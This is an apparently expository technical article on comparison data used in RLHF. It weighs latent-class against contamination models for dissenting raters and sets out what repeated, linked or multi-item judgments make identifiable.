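# Rater Disagreement in Comparison Data: Latent-Class Models and Contamination Models

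## Two explanations for a rater who disagrees

Comparison data record which of two items a rater judged to be better. The rater is usually a person but can be a model, and the items might be essays, election candidates, or two chatbot answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a chatbot example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the second answer won the comparison. Developers collect many such judgments because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. They then fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and train the chatbot (the policy) to produce answers that score well.

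Some raters repeatedly disagree with most of the others. They may belong to a group with its own consistent preferences. Or their answers may carry no usable information about anyone's preferences, because they clicked at random, misread the instructions or tried to spoil the data. A latent-class model assumes the first explanation and uses their answers as evidence of a second set of preferences, while a contamination model assumes the second and is designed to limit how much those answers distort the estimates.

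### How much disagreement one set of scores allows

Both accounts build on the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each item i has a score u(i), and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(u(i) − u(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 into 0.73, a difference of 2 into 0.88 and a difference of 3 into 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), so analysts fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. A chatbot's reward model uses the same formula, but a neural network computes the score from the question and the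 answer together.

Where raters rank several items at once, the Plackett-Luce model extends the idea. It builds the ranking from the top: the rater picks a best item from the full set, then a best item from what remains, and so on, each time with probability proportional to e raised to the item's score. For three items:

P(A first, B second, C third) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C)) × e^u(B) / (e^u(B) + e^u(C))

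With scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 this comes to 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With only two items the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

A single Bradley-Terry model allows a good deal of disagreement. If two raters share the same scores and compare two items one point apart, each picks the higher-scored item with probability 0.73. They therefore give opposite answers 39% of the time, as does one rater who judges the same pair twice. This disagreement needs no special explanation, and an analyst who treated every difference between two raters as a sign of a dissenter would mislabel many raters.

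A single model does not allow for lasting differences between raters. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula gives every rater the same preferences, although real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common fix is to give each rater a reliability parameter β, which multiplies the score difference inside σ. A rater with a large β follows the shared scores closely, and one with β = 0 picks either item with equal probability. This accounts for careless raters but not for a rater who has their own reasons for ordering the items differently, because β changes only how closely a rater follows the shared scores.

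### A hundred raters and four items

Suppose 100 raters compare four items, A, B, C and D. Each rater makes 12 comparisons, two on each of the six possible pairs, which gives 1,200 comparisons in all and 200 per pair. Seventy of the raters share the scores A 1.5, B 0.5, C −0.5 and D −1.5. The other thirty share the scores B 1.5, D 0.5, A −0.5 and C −1.5. The analyst sees only the answers. The table gives the expected share of comparisons that the first-named item wins.

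| Pair | Seventy raters | Thirty raters | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| A over D | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| B over C | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B over D | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| C over D | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

For A against B, the score difference is 1 in the larger group and −2 in the smaller, so the shares choosing A are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−2) = 0.12. Pooling gives 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.55. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude the two items are about equally good, even though the larger group favors A while the smaller favors B.

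In the pooled column, A beats B slightly more often than not, so under a single Bradley-Terry model A has the higher score and must do better than B against every other item. Yet B beats D in 84% of comparisons and A beats D in only 75%, a pattern that no single set of scores can produce. This misfit does not identify its cause, however. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, on any one pair, a stable split of opinion and mere wavering explain forced choices from unnamed raters equally well.

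Counting how often each rater goes against the majority's ranking doesn't distinguish the thirty raters with firm preferences from people who click at random without reading the items. A rater from the group of seventy goes against that ranking in about 2 of 12 comparisons, through ordinary wavering. A rater from the group of thirty does so in about 6, as would someone who clicks at random.

### Dissenters as a class

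A latent-class model supposes that the raters fall into K unobserved groups. Class k has its own scores uₖ and makes up a share wₖ of the raters, and the shares sum to one. For one comparison by a rater whose class nobody knows, the chance that i beats j is a weighted sum of K Bradley-Terry models:

P(i beats j) = w₁σ(u₁(i) − u₁(j)) + … + wₖσ(uₖ(i) − uₖ(j)), with k running up to K

In the example, K is 2 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Fang and colleagues give this formula in their survey and describe such mixtures as notoriously hard to analyse. Replacing each Bradley-Terry term with a Plackett-Luce term gives the version for rankings.

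The formula allows the class to attach to either the rater or the comparison. In the example, each rater belongs to one class and answers all 12 comparisons from that class's scores, so the probability of the full set of answers is a weighted sum of K products, each with 12 factors. The shared class links the rater's answers to one another. *MiCRo* (2025), a method for chatbot preference data, instead attaches the class to the comparison. Each recorded preference comes from one of K subpopulations, with weights that depend on the question the user asked. This suits data where raters' names are missing or where the same person applies different standards to code and to poetry.

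### Dissenters as contamination

The contamination model comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a paper that first appeared in 1964, considered measurements of which most follow a normal distribution and some do not, and looked for estimators somewhere between the mean and the median. In its general form the model is

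F = (1 − ε)P + εQ

where F is the distribution of the data the analyst sees, P is the clean distribution, Q is the corruption distribution and ε is the contaminated share. For comparison data, P is a Bradley-Terry model with one true set of scores. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, spell out the two conventions that usually go with it: ε is below one half, and the analyst assumes nothing about Q.

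Before using the model, an analyst has to decide what unit is contaminated, which could be a single comparison. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses this definition for chatbot data, with each recorded preference having probability ε of being the reverse of the right one. It warns that more than 20% of the labels in a preference dataset may be wrong. At ε = 0.2, an item that should win 73% of its comparisons wins 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 64%. Every rater's answers move a little closer to an even split, and no rater stands out as a dissenter.

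Alternatively, the contaminated unit could be a whole rater, all of whose answers come from Q. This version competes directly with a latent-class model, since both divide raters into groups. The two versions of contamination also call for different remedies, as Hubert and colleagues point out for data tables in general, where a whole row or only a single cell may be bad. If each cell is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, then a row of d cells contains at least one bad cell with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^d. For a rater with 12 comparisons and ε = 0.05, this probability is 46%. Throwing out every rater with a bad answer would then remove nearly half the panel, even though only one comparison in twenty is bad.

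Corruption may also be random or deliberate. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. In Huber's model, the bad data points are independent draws from one distribution Q. An oblivious adversary can coordinate the bad points but must choose them before seeing the good ones. An adaptive adversary looks at the good data first and then chooses which points to replace. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian takes about the same number of samples against either adversary, but testing whether that mean is zero can take more against the adaptive one.

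Some work on comparison data assumes strong adversaries. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each honest answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip only a fixed number. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) instead assumes that some raters are malicious. These raters know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and they can collude. A standard algorithm that is optimal on clean Bradley-Terry data does badly when even a small constant fraction of raters are malicious.

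Most bad answers probably have a more ordinary cause than sabotage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped raters' stated preferences between unfamiliar texts, and raters missed 91% of the swaps. This makes it harder to treat every recorded preference as a settled opinion, which gives the contamination account some initial plausibility even where nobody has a motive to cheat. It does not show that the original choices were random, because a rater who missed a swap may still have had a reason for the first choice.

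### Any second class can pass as contamination

We cannot use data to choose between the two models in their general forms. In the example's two-class model, 70% of raters follow one set of scores and 30% follow another. If we call the first group's distribution P and the second group's Q, and set ε = 0.3, we get Huber's model, which gives every possible set of answers the same probability as the two-class model does. The same holds with more classes, because Q can itself be a mixture of all the smaller ones. Since Q can be any distribution, data that fit a latent-class model with a majority class fit a contamination model equally well, and no amount of such data can refute contamination in general.

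The data also don't determine which group is the clean one. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to build a clustering algorithm. The algorithm starts from a method for data in which most points may be corrupt, which returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of them close to the truth. When the data are a mixture of well-separated groups, the method has to list every group's centre, because any group could be the "true" one with the rest as outliers. The convention that ε stays below one half removes the ambiguity by treating the majority as clean. The analyst has to assume this, and the assumption doesn't identify a clean group among three classes of equal size, because none is a majority.

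If Q is unrestricted, the data don't determine even the size of the contaminated share, ε. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives the short argument. If we move ten of the seventy majority raters into the contaminated group, 60% of the raters are clean and 40% are contaminated, and the new Q is three quarters dissenters and one quarter ordinary majority raters. The observable data don't change. To give ε a definite value, the analyst has to restrict Q, for example by ruling out any Q that has a portion of P mixed into it.

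In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) call Huber's model quite pessimistic because, with a fixed contaminated share and an arbitrary Q, the estimation error may not vanish however much data is collected. Restricting Q with natural conditions gives better guarantees and also makes the account testable.

Contamination models often assume that contaminated raters either click at random or reverse the clean raters' preferences. Under random clicking, each item in a pair wins with probability one half. Under exact reversal, contaminated raters prefer i to j exactly as often as clean raters prefer j to i. Both behaviors fit a Bradley-Terry model. Random clicking corresponds to a class with four equal scores, and reversal to a class with the majority's scores with their signs changed. A contamination model that is specific enough to test may therefore be a latent-class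 model whose second set of scores the analyst has fixed in advance. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) uses a model of this sort, in which a faithful population follows the true scores and an adversarial population answers against them.

The example shows how such a test can work. Pick out the raters who chose B over A both times. Some are dissenters and some are majority raters who happened to waver twice. Their remaining answers should look different depending on what the thirty dissenters are:

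| If the thirty dissenters | Chance of choosing D over C | Chance of choosing C over B |
|---|---|---|
| have the scores B 1.5, D 0.5, A −0.5, C −1.5 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| click at random | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| reverse the majority's preferences | 0.62 | 0.62 |

An analyst can use the data to check whether the dissenters' answers have structure, meaning that some of a rater's answers help predict the others more than random clicking or reversal would. This requires linked comparisons, where the analyst knows which answers came from the same rater. If the answers do have structure, the analyst can still call the dissenters contaminated, but only by choosing a contaminating distribution Q that amounts to a second set of scores.

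Structure in a rater's answers does not settle whether they deserve any weight. A rater who misunderstood the instructions and always marked the worse answer could give exactly the same perfectly structured data as one who sincerely likes what the majority dislikes. Lack of structure does not prove bad faith either, since a careful rater who finds all four items equally good can only answer a forced choice honestly by picking almost at random. Hubert and colleagues observe that outliers may be gross errors or valuable information, and Saravanan and colleagues decline to treat every persistent disagreement as meaningful pluralism. Liu and colleagues argue that before choosing a richer model, the analyst has to decide what to estimate: an average of everyone's preferences, one subgroup's, each individual's, or some robust aggregate. The thirty raters who favour B and D could contribute the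 same 360 comparisons whether they are the product's most experienced users, whose scores belong in that estimate, or people the maker of B is paying, whose scores probably do not.

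## What the data must contain to separate the two

Suppose 70% of the answers to one question favour item A over item B. At least three populations of raters could have produced that figure. In a wavering population, every rater picks A with probability 0.7. In a divided population, 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B. In a population with random clickers, 40% always pick A and the other 60% click at random without reading, so half of their answers go to A (0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7).

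These populations differ in how often a rater who answers the same question twice gives two different answers. Comparing one rater with another doesn't separate them, because two raters chosen at random give opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, in every population.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater asked twice disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering: every rater picks A with probability 0.7 | 42% | 42% |
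| Divided: 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% |
| Random clickers: 40% always pick A, 60% click at random | 42% | 30% |

In the last row, only the random clickers change their answers, and they do so half the time, which gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

So what an analyst can conclude depends on what the dataset records, whichever model they fit. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. If it is not identifiable, neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will recover it.

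### What anonymous answers leave open

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what forced choices from unnamed raters determine. In their model each rater has a stable type. Faced with a given pair, the rater may prefer the first item, prefer the second, or have no preference, which covers ties, refusals and items the rater cannot compare. A rater's lean m is the chance of preferring the first item minus the chance of preferring the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. Three quantities then describe the population's view of that pair:

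- μ, the average of m across raters, is the overall lean.
- τ, the variance of m across raters, is the persistent disagreement.
- α is the average chance of having no preference.

If the interface forces a choice, a rater with no preference in the model picks either item with equal probability. The first item's share of the answers is then (1 + μ)/2, so an analyst with anonymous answers can learn only μ. In the example, μ is 0.4 in all three populations, but τ is 0 in the wavering population, 0.84 in the divided one and 0.24 in the one with random clickers.

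The other two quantities can lie anywhere in the region

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

With μ = 0.4, α can take any value from 0 to 0.6, and τ any value from 0 to 0.84 − α. For every such pair, Saravanan and colleagues construct a population that produces exactly the 70% in the data. The range of possible pairs is largest when the answers split evenly. A 50% share could come from raters who all waver, from two equal camps with fixed opinions, or from raters who have no preference at all. If two populations with the same μ should be treated differently, any test that uses only anonymous answers will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

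This impossibility result assumes one forced answer per unnamed rater and treats each pair separately. It makes no assumption about how a rater's answers on different pairs are related, so it does not use the Bradley-Terry model. A more structured model might therefore do better.

Assuming that raters who click without reading choose by a fair coin makes the analyst's task easier. If these raters, 60% of the total, instead favour whichever item is on the left, and A is on the left often enough to get two thirds of their clicks, A's share rises from 70% to 80% although nobody's preferences have changed. The analyst can then no longer learn even μ.

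Adding an abstain button lets an analyst estimate α, as the share of raters who press it, and μ, as the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, but not τ. The button can also help show who the 60% are. About 60% of all answers will be abstentions if these raters read both items and find them equally good, but only 20% will be if they press one of the three buttons at random. However, α combines ties, refusals and incomparable items, and separating those requires more buttons.

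### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. Code an answer for A as +1 and an answer for B as −1. A rater with lean m gives two answers that each average m. If the two answers are independent given the rater's type, their product averages m². Averaging over raters gives μ² + τ, so

τ = (average product of a rater's two answers) − μ²

This is the covariance between the two answers. Saravanan and colleagues also state it in terms of disagreement rates: the rate between different raters minus the rate within one rater equals τ/2. With random clickers, the difference is 42% − 30% = 12 percentage points, so τ is 0.24.

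The formula fails if raters remember their first answers. If half the raters in the wavering population repeated their first answer from memory, disagreement within raters would fall from 42% to 21%. The analyst would then estimate τ as 0.42, although every rater in that population is the same. Leaving a long gap before asking again and swapping the order of the items should reduce the problem, but the analyst can't confirm from the data that it is gone.

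How many repeats does this take? Saravanan and colleagues consider an analyst who wants to sort questions by whether τ and α exceed chosen thresholds. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, Q the number of questions and δ the tolerated chance of any mistake. For each question, these numbers are enough:

- repeated pairs of answers: (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)
- anonymous forced choices: (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)
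- answers with an abstain option: (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

For a single question with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds come to about 15,300 repeated pairs, 61,300 anonymous answers and 960 answers with the abstain option. Few projects could collect this much data, but the bounds are guarantees for the worst case, and far less is often enough. For example, if 100 raters from the population with random clickers answer twice, about 30 will change their answer. With pure wavering, about 42 would, a difference of 2.4 standard errors.

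The paper's tests all use synthetic data based on the constructions in the proofs. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of question with matching values of μ: some with little persistent disagreement and few raters without a preference, some with τ = 0.35, and some with α = 0.35. Each question had 512 anonymous answers, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with an abstain option. A rule that used only the anonymous answers did little better than chance. Adding repeats identified the questions with high τ but not those with high α, and adding the abstain option did the opposite. Sorting all three kinds reliably required both. The simulations confirm the algebra and suggest that a small set of repeats can be enough. They provide no evidence that real raters answer independently the second time or choose either answer with equal probability when they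 have no preference.

### Why repeats do not identify bad raters

In the population with random clickers, τ is 0.24, even though only one group has any preference. The clickers have a lean of 0 and the others a lean of 1, a difference as stable as one between two opinions. The sorting rule in the simulations recommends personalising the system when τ is above 0.15 and α is below 0.15. Without an abstain option to reveal α, an analyst who followed the τ part of the rule would try to personalise the system for people who never read the items.

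A sincere minority can produce exactly the same repeated answers as random clickers. Suppose no rater clicks at random, 60% pick A nine times in ten, and the other 40% pick B six times in ten. A's share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. Of the raters asked twice, 55% pick A both times, 15% pick B both times, and 30% give one answer of each kind. The population with random clickers gives the same three percentages.

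The two populations match because two answers per rater determine only the mean and variance of the leans, which are the same in both. Asking a third time would help a little. In the population with random clickers, 47.5% of raters would pick A all three times, compared with 46.3% in the one with a sincere minority. Even unlimited repeats would at best show that some raters pick A half the time, which careful but indifferent raters also do.

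Having raters judge the same pair more than once therefore distinguishes wavering from stable differences between raters, but it doesn't distinguish a minority with different preferences from bad raters. To do that, the analyst needs each rater's judgments on different pairs, linked to that rater. Someone who is indifferent between A and B may have firm views about C and D, while someone who clicks at random has none on any pair.

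Even two comparisons per rater can be informative. In the earlier example of seventy majority raters and thirty dissenters, suppose each rater compares only A with B and B with C, once each. The table shows how often raters pick B over C, given their choice between A and B.

| If the thirty dissenters | B over C, among raters who chose A over B | B over C, among raters who chose B over A |
|---|---|---|
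| have their own scores | 75% | 86% |
| click at random | 68% | 63% |
| reverse the majority's preferences | 67% | 48% |

The majority prefers A to B and B to C. If the dissenters click at random or reverse the majority's preferences, a rater who goes against the majority on one pair is more likely to go against it on the other. This may not hold if the dissenters have their own ranking. Here, the thirty like B best, so raters who chose B over A are more likely to side with the majority on B against C. With 400 raters, the gap between 75% and 86% is about three standard errors.

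A gap in that direction is evidence against both of the usual corruption models, provided the clean raters share one set of scores. The opposite gap is less conclusive, because sincerely reversed preferences and misread instructions look the same in the data.

### How strongly raters feel

An analyst who accepts the latent-class account may still want to train a single policy, for instance on the average of the classes' scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons are not enough for this. With at least two items, at least two types of rater and any continuous relation between score differences and choices, no method is guaranteed even to rank the items correctly by average score.

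The A–B pair from the four-item example shows why. The majority scores A one point above B and the minority scores it two points below. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, slightly in A's favor, and A wins 55% of comparisons. If the minority instead scored A four points below B and the majority scored it 1.23 points above, A would still win 55%, but the average difference would be −0.34, in B's favor. A rater who already picks B nearly every time can't pick it much more often, even if their preference for B is stronger.

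Shirali and colleagues also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of the score difference across types from anonymous data. M-estimators choose parameters by minimising a sum of losses, one for each data point, so they include maximum likelihood and most methods for training reward models.

Both results assume that nobody recorded which answers came from the same person. If the dataset instead contains two comparisons from each person, the analyst can train a model J to predict the chance that one person picks a given item in both. The two comparisons can involve different questions. To estimate the variance for one pair, the analyst evaluates J as though the person had answered that pair twice:

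V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(d)²

Here J₁ is the predicted chance of picking a given item both times, J₂ is the predicted chance of picking it first and the other item second, and d is the average score difference. The numerator is the variance across raters of the chance of picking the item, which equals τ/4. This is the same covariance identity as before, with a trained model's predictions in place of actual repeats. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function converts the variance of choice probabilities into an approximate variance of scores.

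The conversion is rough when raters hold strong views. In the original example, the formula gives 1.26 for A against B, but the true variance of the score difference is 0.7 × 0.3 × 3² = 1.89. Shirali and colleagues use V to correct Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In a simulation with three equally common types, the correction moved the policy away from answers midway between the types' favourites and towards those with the highest average score.

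But the correction doesn't depend on the source of the variance. Raters who click at random add to V just as a group with a different opinion would, and an average over all raters counts them as a type that scores every item equally. Linked comparisons help here only if the analyst has already decided that all the raters belong in the average.

Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which a rater of every type answers every question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all types pick i rather than all picking j equal e raised to the sum of their score differences. The average score difference can therefore be estimated from unanimous answers, up to a known factor. But with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the correct policy has to discard every question on which the types disagree. The alternative is to fit one reward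 model per type and average them. Either way, the analyst must already know each rater's type, which is what a latent-class model is used to infer.

### Choosing among three items

Offering each rater more items can also yield more information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study raters who score an item by a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between raters. They ask whether single answers from an unlimited number of raters would reveal how those weights are distributed.

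One choice between two items per rater is not enough to separate the two models. Suppose half the raters have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. Raters in one half choose an item with the same probability that raters in the other half reject it, so every pair splits 50–50. This is true for any β, including β = 0, where everyone chooses at random. Anonymous pairs therefore cannot distinguish two groups with strong, opposed preferences from raters who all choose at random.

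A single choice from three items can distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from random clickers. In one example, half the raters have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for the three items, and the other half have −2, 0 and 2. When asked for the best item, each half picks its own favourite 87% of the time, the middle item 12% of the time and its least favourite 2% of the time. Over both halves, the middle item gets 12% of the choices and each extreme item gets 44%, whereas random clickers would give each item a third.

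Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. One choice per rater from at least three options identifies the whole distribution of weights if three further conditions hold: the distribution does not have extremely heavy tails, the features of the items vary in every direction around zero, and the items a rater sees do not depend on the rater's weights. The last condition would fail if, for example, programmers chose which questions to rate and mostly chose questions about code. The third option in what Chidambaram and colleagues call "ternary" data is another item to choose, not a button for a tie.

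In one experiment, simulated raters each answered once, choosing the phrase that best matched their personality. Two groups, each making up 30% of the raters, had exactly opposite personalities, and the remaining 40% formed a third group. When raters chose between two phrases, the best-matching policy predicted the opposed groups' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, barely better than chance. With three phrases, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both opposed groups but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third group. Training with plentiful data and known group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed groups. Three-way choices made the groups recoverable in principle, but with only one answer per rater, most of the gap between the opposed groups' accuracy and these higher figures remained.

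Many varied two-way comparisons from the same rater are also sufficient. If the feature differences in a rater's comparisons span the feature space, the rater's choice probabilities determine the weights. Spanning the space requires at least as many different comparisons as weights. This assumes the choice probabilities are known, but a real rater gives only single answers, so in practice the number would be larger.

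### When the classes are recoverable

Fitting a latent-class model means recovering each class's share and scores, which takes more than evidence that classes exist. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) examines when this is possible for a population of k Plackett-Luce classes in which every rater ranks all m items.

A mixture is strictly identifiable if no two settings of the shares and scores give the same probabilities, apart from settings that only renumber the classes. It is generically identifiable if this holds for all settings except a set of measure zero, just as a line has no area within a plane. Shares and scores drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of landing on an exception.

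Their bounds are as follows:

- With m ≤ 2k − 1 items, k classes are not strictly identifiable. Two classes therefore need at least four items and three classes at least six.
- For two classes, four items are also enough for strict identifiability.
- With six or more items, the mixture is generically identifiable for any k up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the exclamation mark denotes a factorial. That allows two classes with six items, six classes with eight items and 24 classes with ten.

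Because of the bounds, Zhao and colleagues questioned whether the four voting blocs in an earlier analysis of a five-candidate Irish election are unique.

The first bound matters for choosing between a minority and noise. Its proof uses classes in which all items but one have equal scores, so each class is described by the chance of ranking the odd item first. With three items, A, B and C, the same construction gives two example populations. In one, two thirds of raters put A first with probability 0.6 and one third put it first with probability 0.2. In the other, five sevenths rank the items at random and two sevenths put A first with probability 0.8. In both, A comes first in 47% of rankings, second in 29% and third in 24%. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings is equally common in the two populations. Full rankings of these three items, however many are collected,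 therefore cannot distinguish a panel with a minority that dislikes A from one with a large number of people who aren't reading. The strict result for two classes rules out such a coincidence when the rankings include a fourth item.

With more than two classes, an analyst has to rely on generic identifiability, which can fail on a set of parameter values of measure zero. A class of random clickers may fall in that set because its scores are all equal.

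Few raters will rank every item. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, therefore extend the analysis to partial rankings. If some raters rank their top l₁ items and others rank a given set of l₂ items, k classes are not identifiable when l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1. Two classes are strictly identifiable from any of the following:

- each rater's top three items in order
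- a mixture of top-two rankings and pairwise comparisons
- full orderings of sets of four items
- single choices from sets of two, three and four items

The last kind of data needs only one answer per rater and no record of who gave it.

In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled a long-open question by proving that two Bradley-Terry classes are generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise comparisons alone, even when the class shares are unknown, if there are at least five items. They wrote the conditions as a system of polynomial equations and used algebra software to check that one well-chosen case has a single solution, apart from swapping the two classes. A general theorem extends this to almost all cases. They obtained similar results for single choices from sets of three items and for full rankings, with at least four items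 overall in each case.

Counting the unknowns makes the theorem's figure of five items plausible. Two classes of n items have 2(n − 1) free scores and one free share. With four items, that makes seven unknowns but only six pairs, each giving one observed proportion, so the scores and share in the four-item example cannot be recovered from anonymous comparisons. With five items, there are nine unknowns and ten proportions. That margin is thin, and the theorem assumes the proportions are known exactly. It also assumes data on every pair among the same five items, but a chatbot dataset often has only one pair of answers to each question.

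This result is compatible with the impossibility results because it makes stronger assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues treat each pair separately and allow any relation between pairs. Shirali and colleagues require a guarantee that holds for every population of types, and they note that extra assumptions might make types identifiable from anonymous data. Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two classes, each with one set of scores that governs all pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues' counterexample, which has two exactly opposed halves, falls in the measure-zero set that generic identifiability excludes.

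The exceptions include two cases this analyst most needs to tell apart. Let p be the chance that a majority rater picks i over j.

- If 70% follow the majority's scores and 30% reverse them, i wins with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.
- If 40% follow the same scores and 60% click at random, i wins with probability 0.4p + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.4p.

The two models give the same choice probabilities for every pair, however many items there are. A 30% minority with opposite tastes and a 60% share of random clickers therefore fit any anonymous dataset equally well. The earlier example of a divided population and a population with random clickers is the case where p = 1 for A against B.

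Linking each rater's answers distinguishes these two cases. For example, if the majority's scores differ by 2 points on each of two pairs, so that p is 0.88, 55% of raters give the majority's answer to both pairs with a reversed minority, compared with 46% with random clickers.

In *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, Mao and Wu (2022) determine how many comparisons must come from the same rater when each of the k classes has a fixed ranking and raters always answer according to their class's ranking. Groups of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 comparisons are enough to recover the rankings and each class's share, and smaller groups are not enough if there are enough items. Two or three classes need groups of two, four to seven need groups of three, and eight need groups of four.

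If there are two classes, their rankings must differ on at least one pair, say A and B. The analyst asks each rater about that pair and one other. The answer about A and B shows which class the rater belongs to, and the other answer counts towards that class's ranking. Varying the second pair across raters recovers both rankings in full, and no rater has to answer more than two questions.

Real raters are inconsistent, which makes the task harder. Mao and Wu also study the Mallows model, in which each rater gives a full ranking, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the class's central ranking. When the rankings are very noisy (the noise parameter φ is close to 1) and the k classes are of equal size, the number of rankings needed grows as (1/(1 − φ))^(2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2). Halving 1 − φ multiplies this number by 4 for a single class but by 16 for two or three classes.

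Neither result covers Bradley-Terry classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tensor method Zhao and colleagues used for their generic result requires at least three comparisons from the same class. An analyst whose raters waver should therefore probably plan for at least three linked comparisons per rater. A random clicker does not fit the fixed-ranking model, because no single ranking describes the clicker's answers.

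The table sets out what each kind of data can settle, assuming plenty of raters.

| Data from each rater | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice between two items, anonymous | The overall lean on each pair; in most cases, two Bradley-Terry classes, given every pair among five or more items | Wavering or stable difference on a single pair; a reversed minority or random clickers |
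| One choice with an abstain option | The overall lean and the share with no preference | Whether disagreement is persistent |
| One choice from three or more items | The distribution of preferences, if items vary enough and raters don't select them | Whether raters with no preference read the items |
| The same pair twice | Wavering or stable difference | A minority or random clickers |
| Two different pairs | Whether dissent on one pair predicts dissent on another; two or three fixed rankings | More than three fixed rankings |
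| ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 different pairs | k fixed rankings and their shares | How many comparisons wavering raters need |
| A full ranking of m items | Two Plackett-Luce classes if m is at least 4; in most cases, up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! classes if m is at least 6 | k classes if m is 2k − 1 or less |
| Many varied pairs, with repeats | Each rater's own scores | Whether the rater is sincere, mistaken or paid |

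## Fitting a contamination model

Huber's equation does not specify the corruption distribution, so an analyst must assume what bad answers look like before fitting a contamination model to comparisons. That assumption determines which data the fit requires, how much corruption it can tolerate, and how it treats raters who are neither careless nor dishonest.

### Reversed answers

Suppose a share η of the comparisons follows the true scores and the rest reverses them. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* analyses this model for η above one half. If i truly beats j with probability p, the share of comparisons that i wins is Y = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). Solving for p recovers the true win rate:

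p = (Y − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1)

With η = 0.7, an item that should win 73% of its comparisons wins only 59%, and the formula turns 59% back into 73%. The algorithm corrects every pair's win rate this way and passes the results to a standard ranking method.

Dividing by 2η − 1 also magnifies the sampling error. At η = 0.7 the divisor is 0.4, so errors grow by a factor of 2.5, and matching the accuracy of clean data takes 2.5², or about 6, times as many comparisons. The paper proves that any method for finding the top K items needs this 1/(2η − 1)² increase, up to a constant factor. If the other 30% click at random instead of reversing their answers, the factor is only 1/η², or about 2, because random clicks add noise but don't systematically cancel honest answers.

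These figures assume that the analyst knows η. If the analyst has to estimate it first, the number of comparisons required for the paper's guarantee grows as 1/(2η − 1)⁴, a factor of 39 at η = 0.7. It is an open question whether a better method could avoid the extra comparisons.

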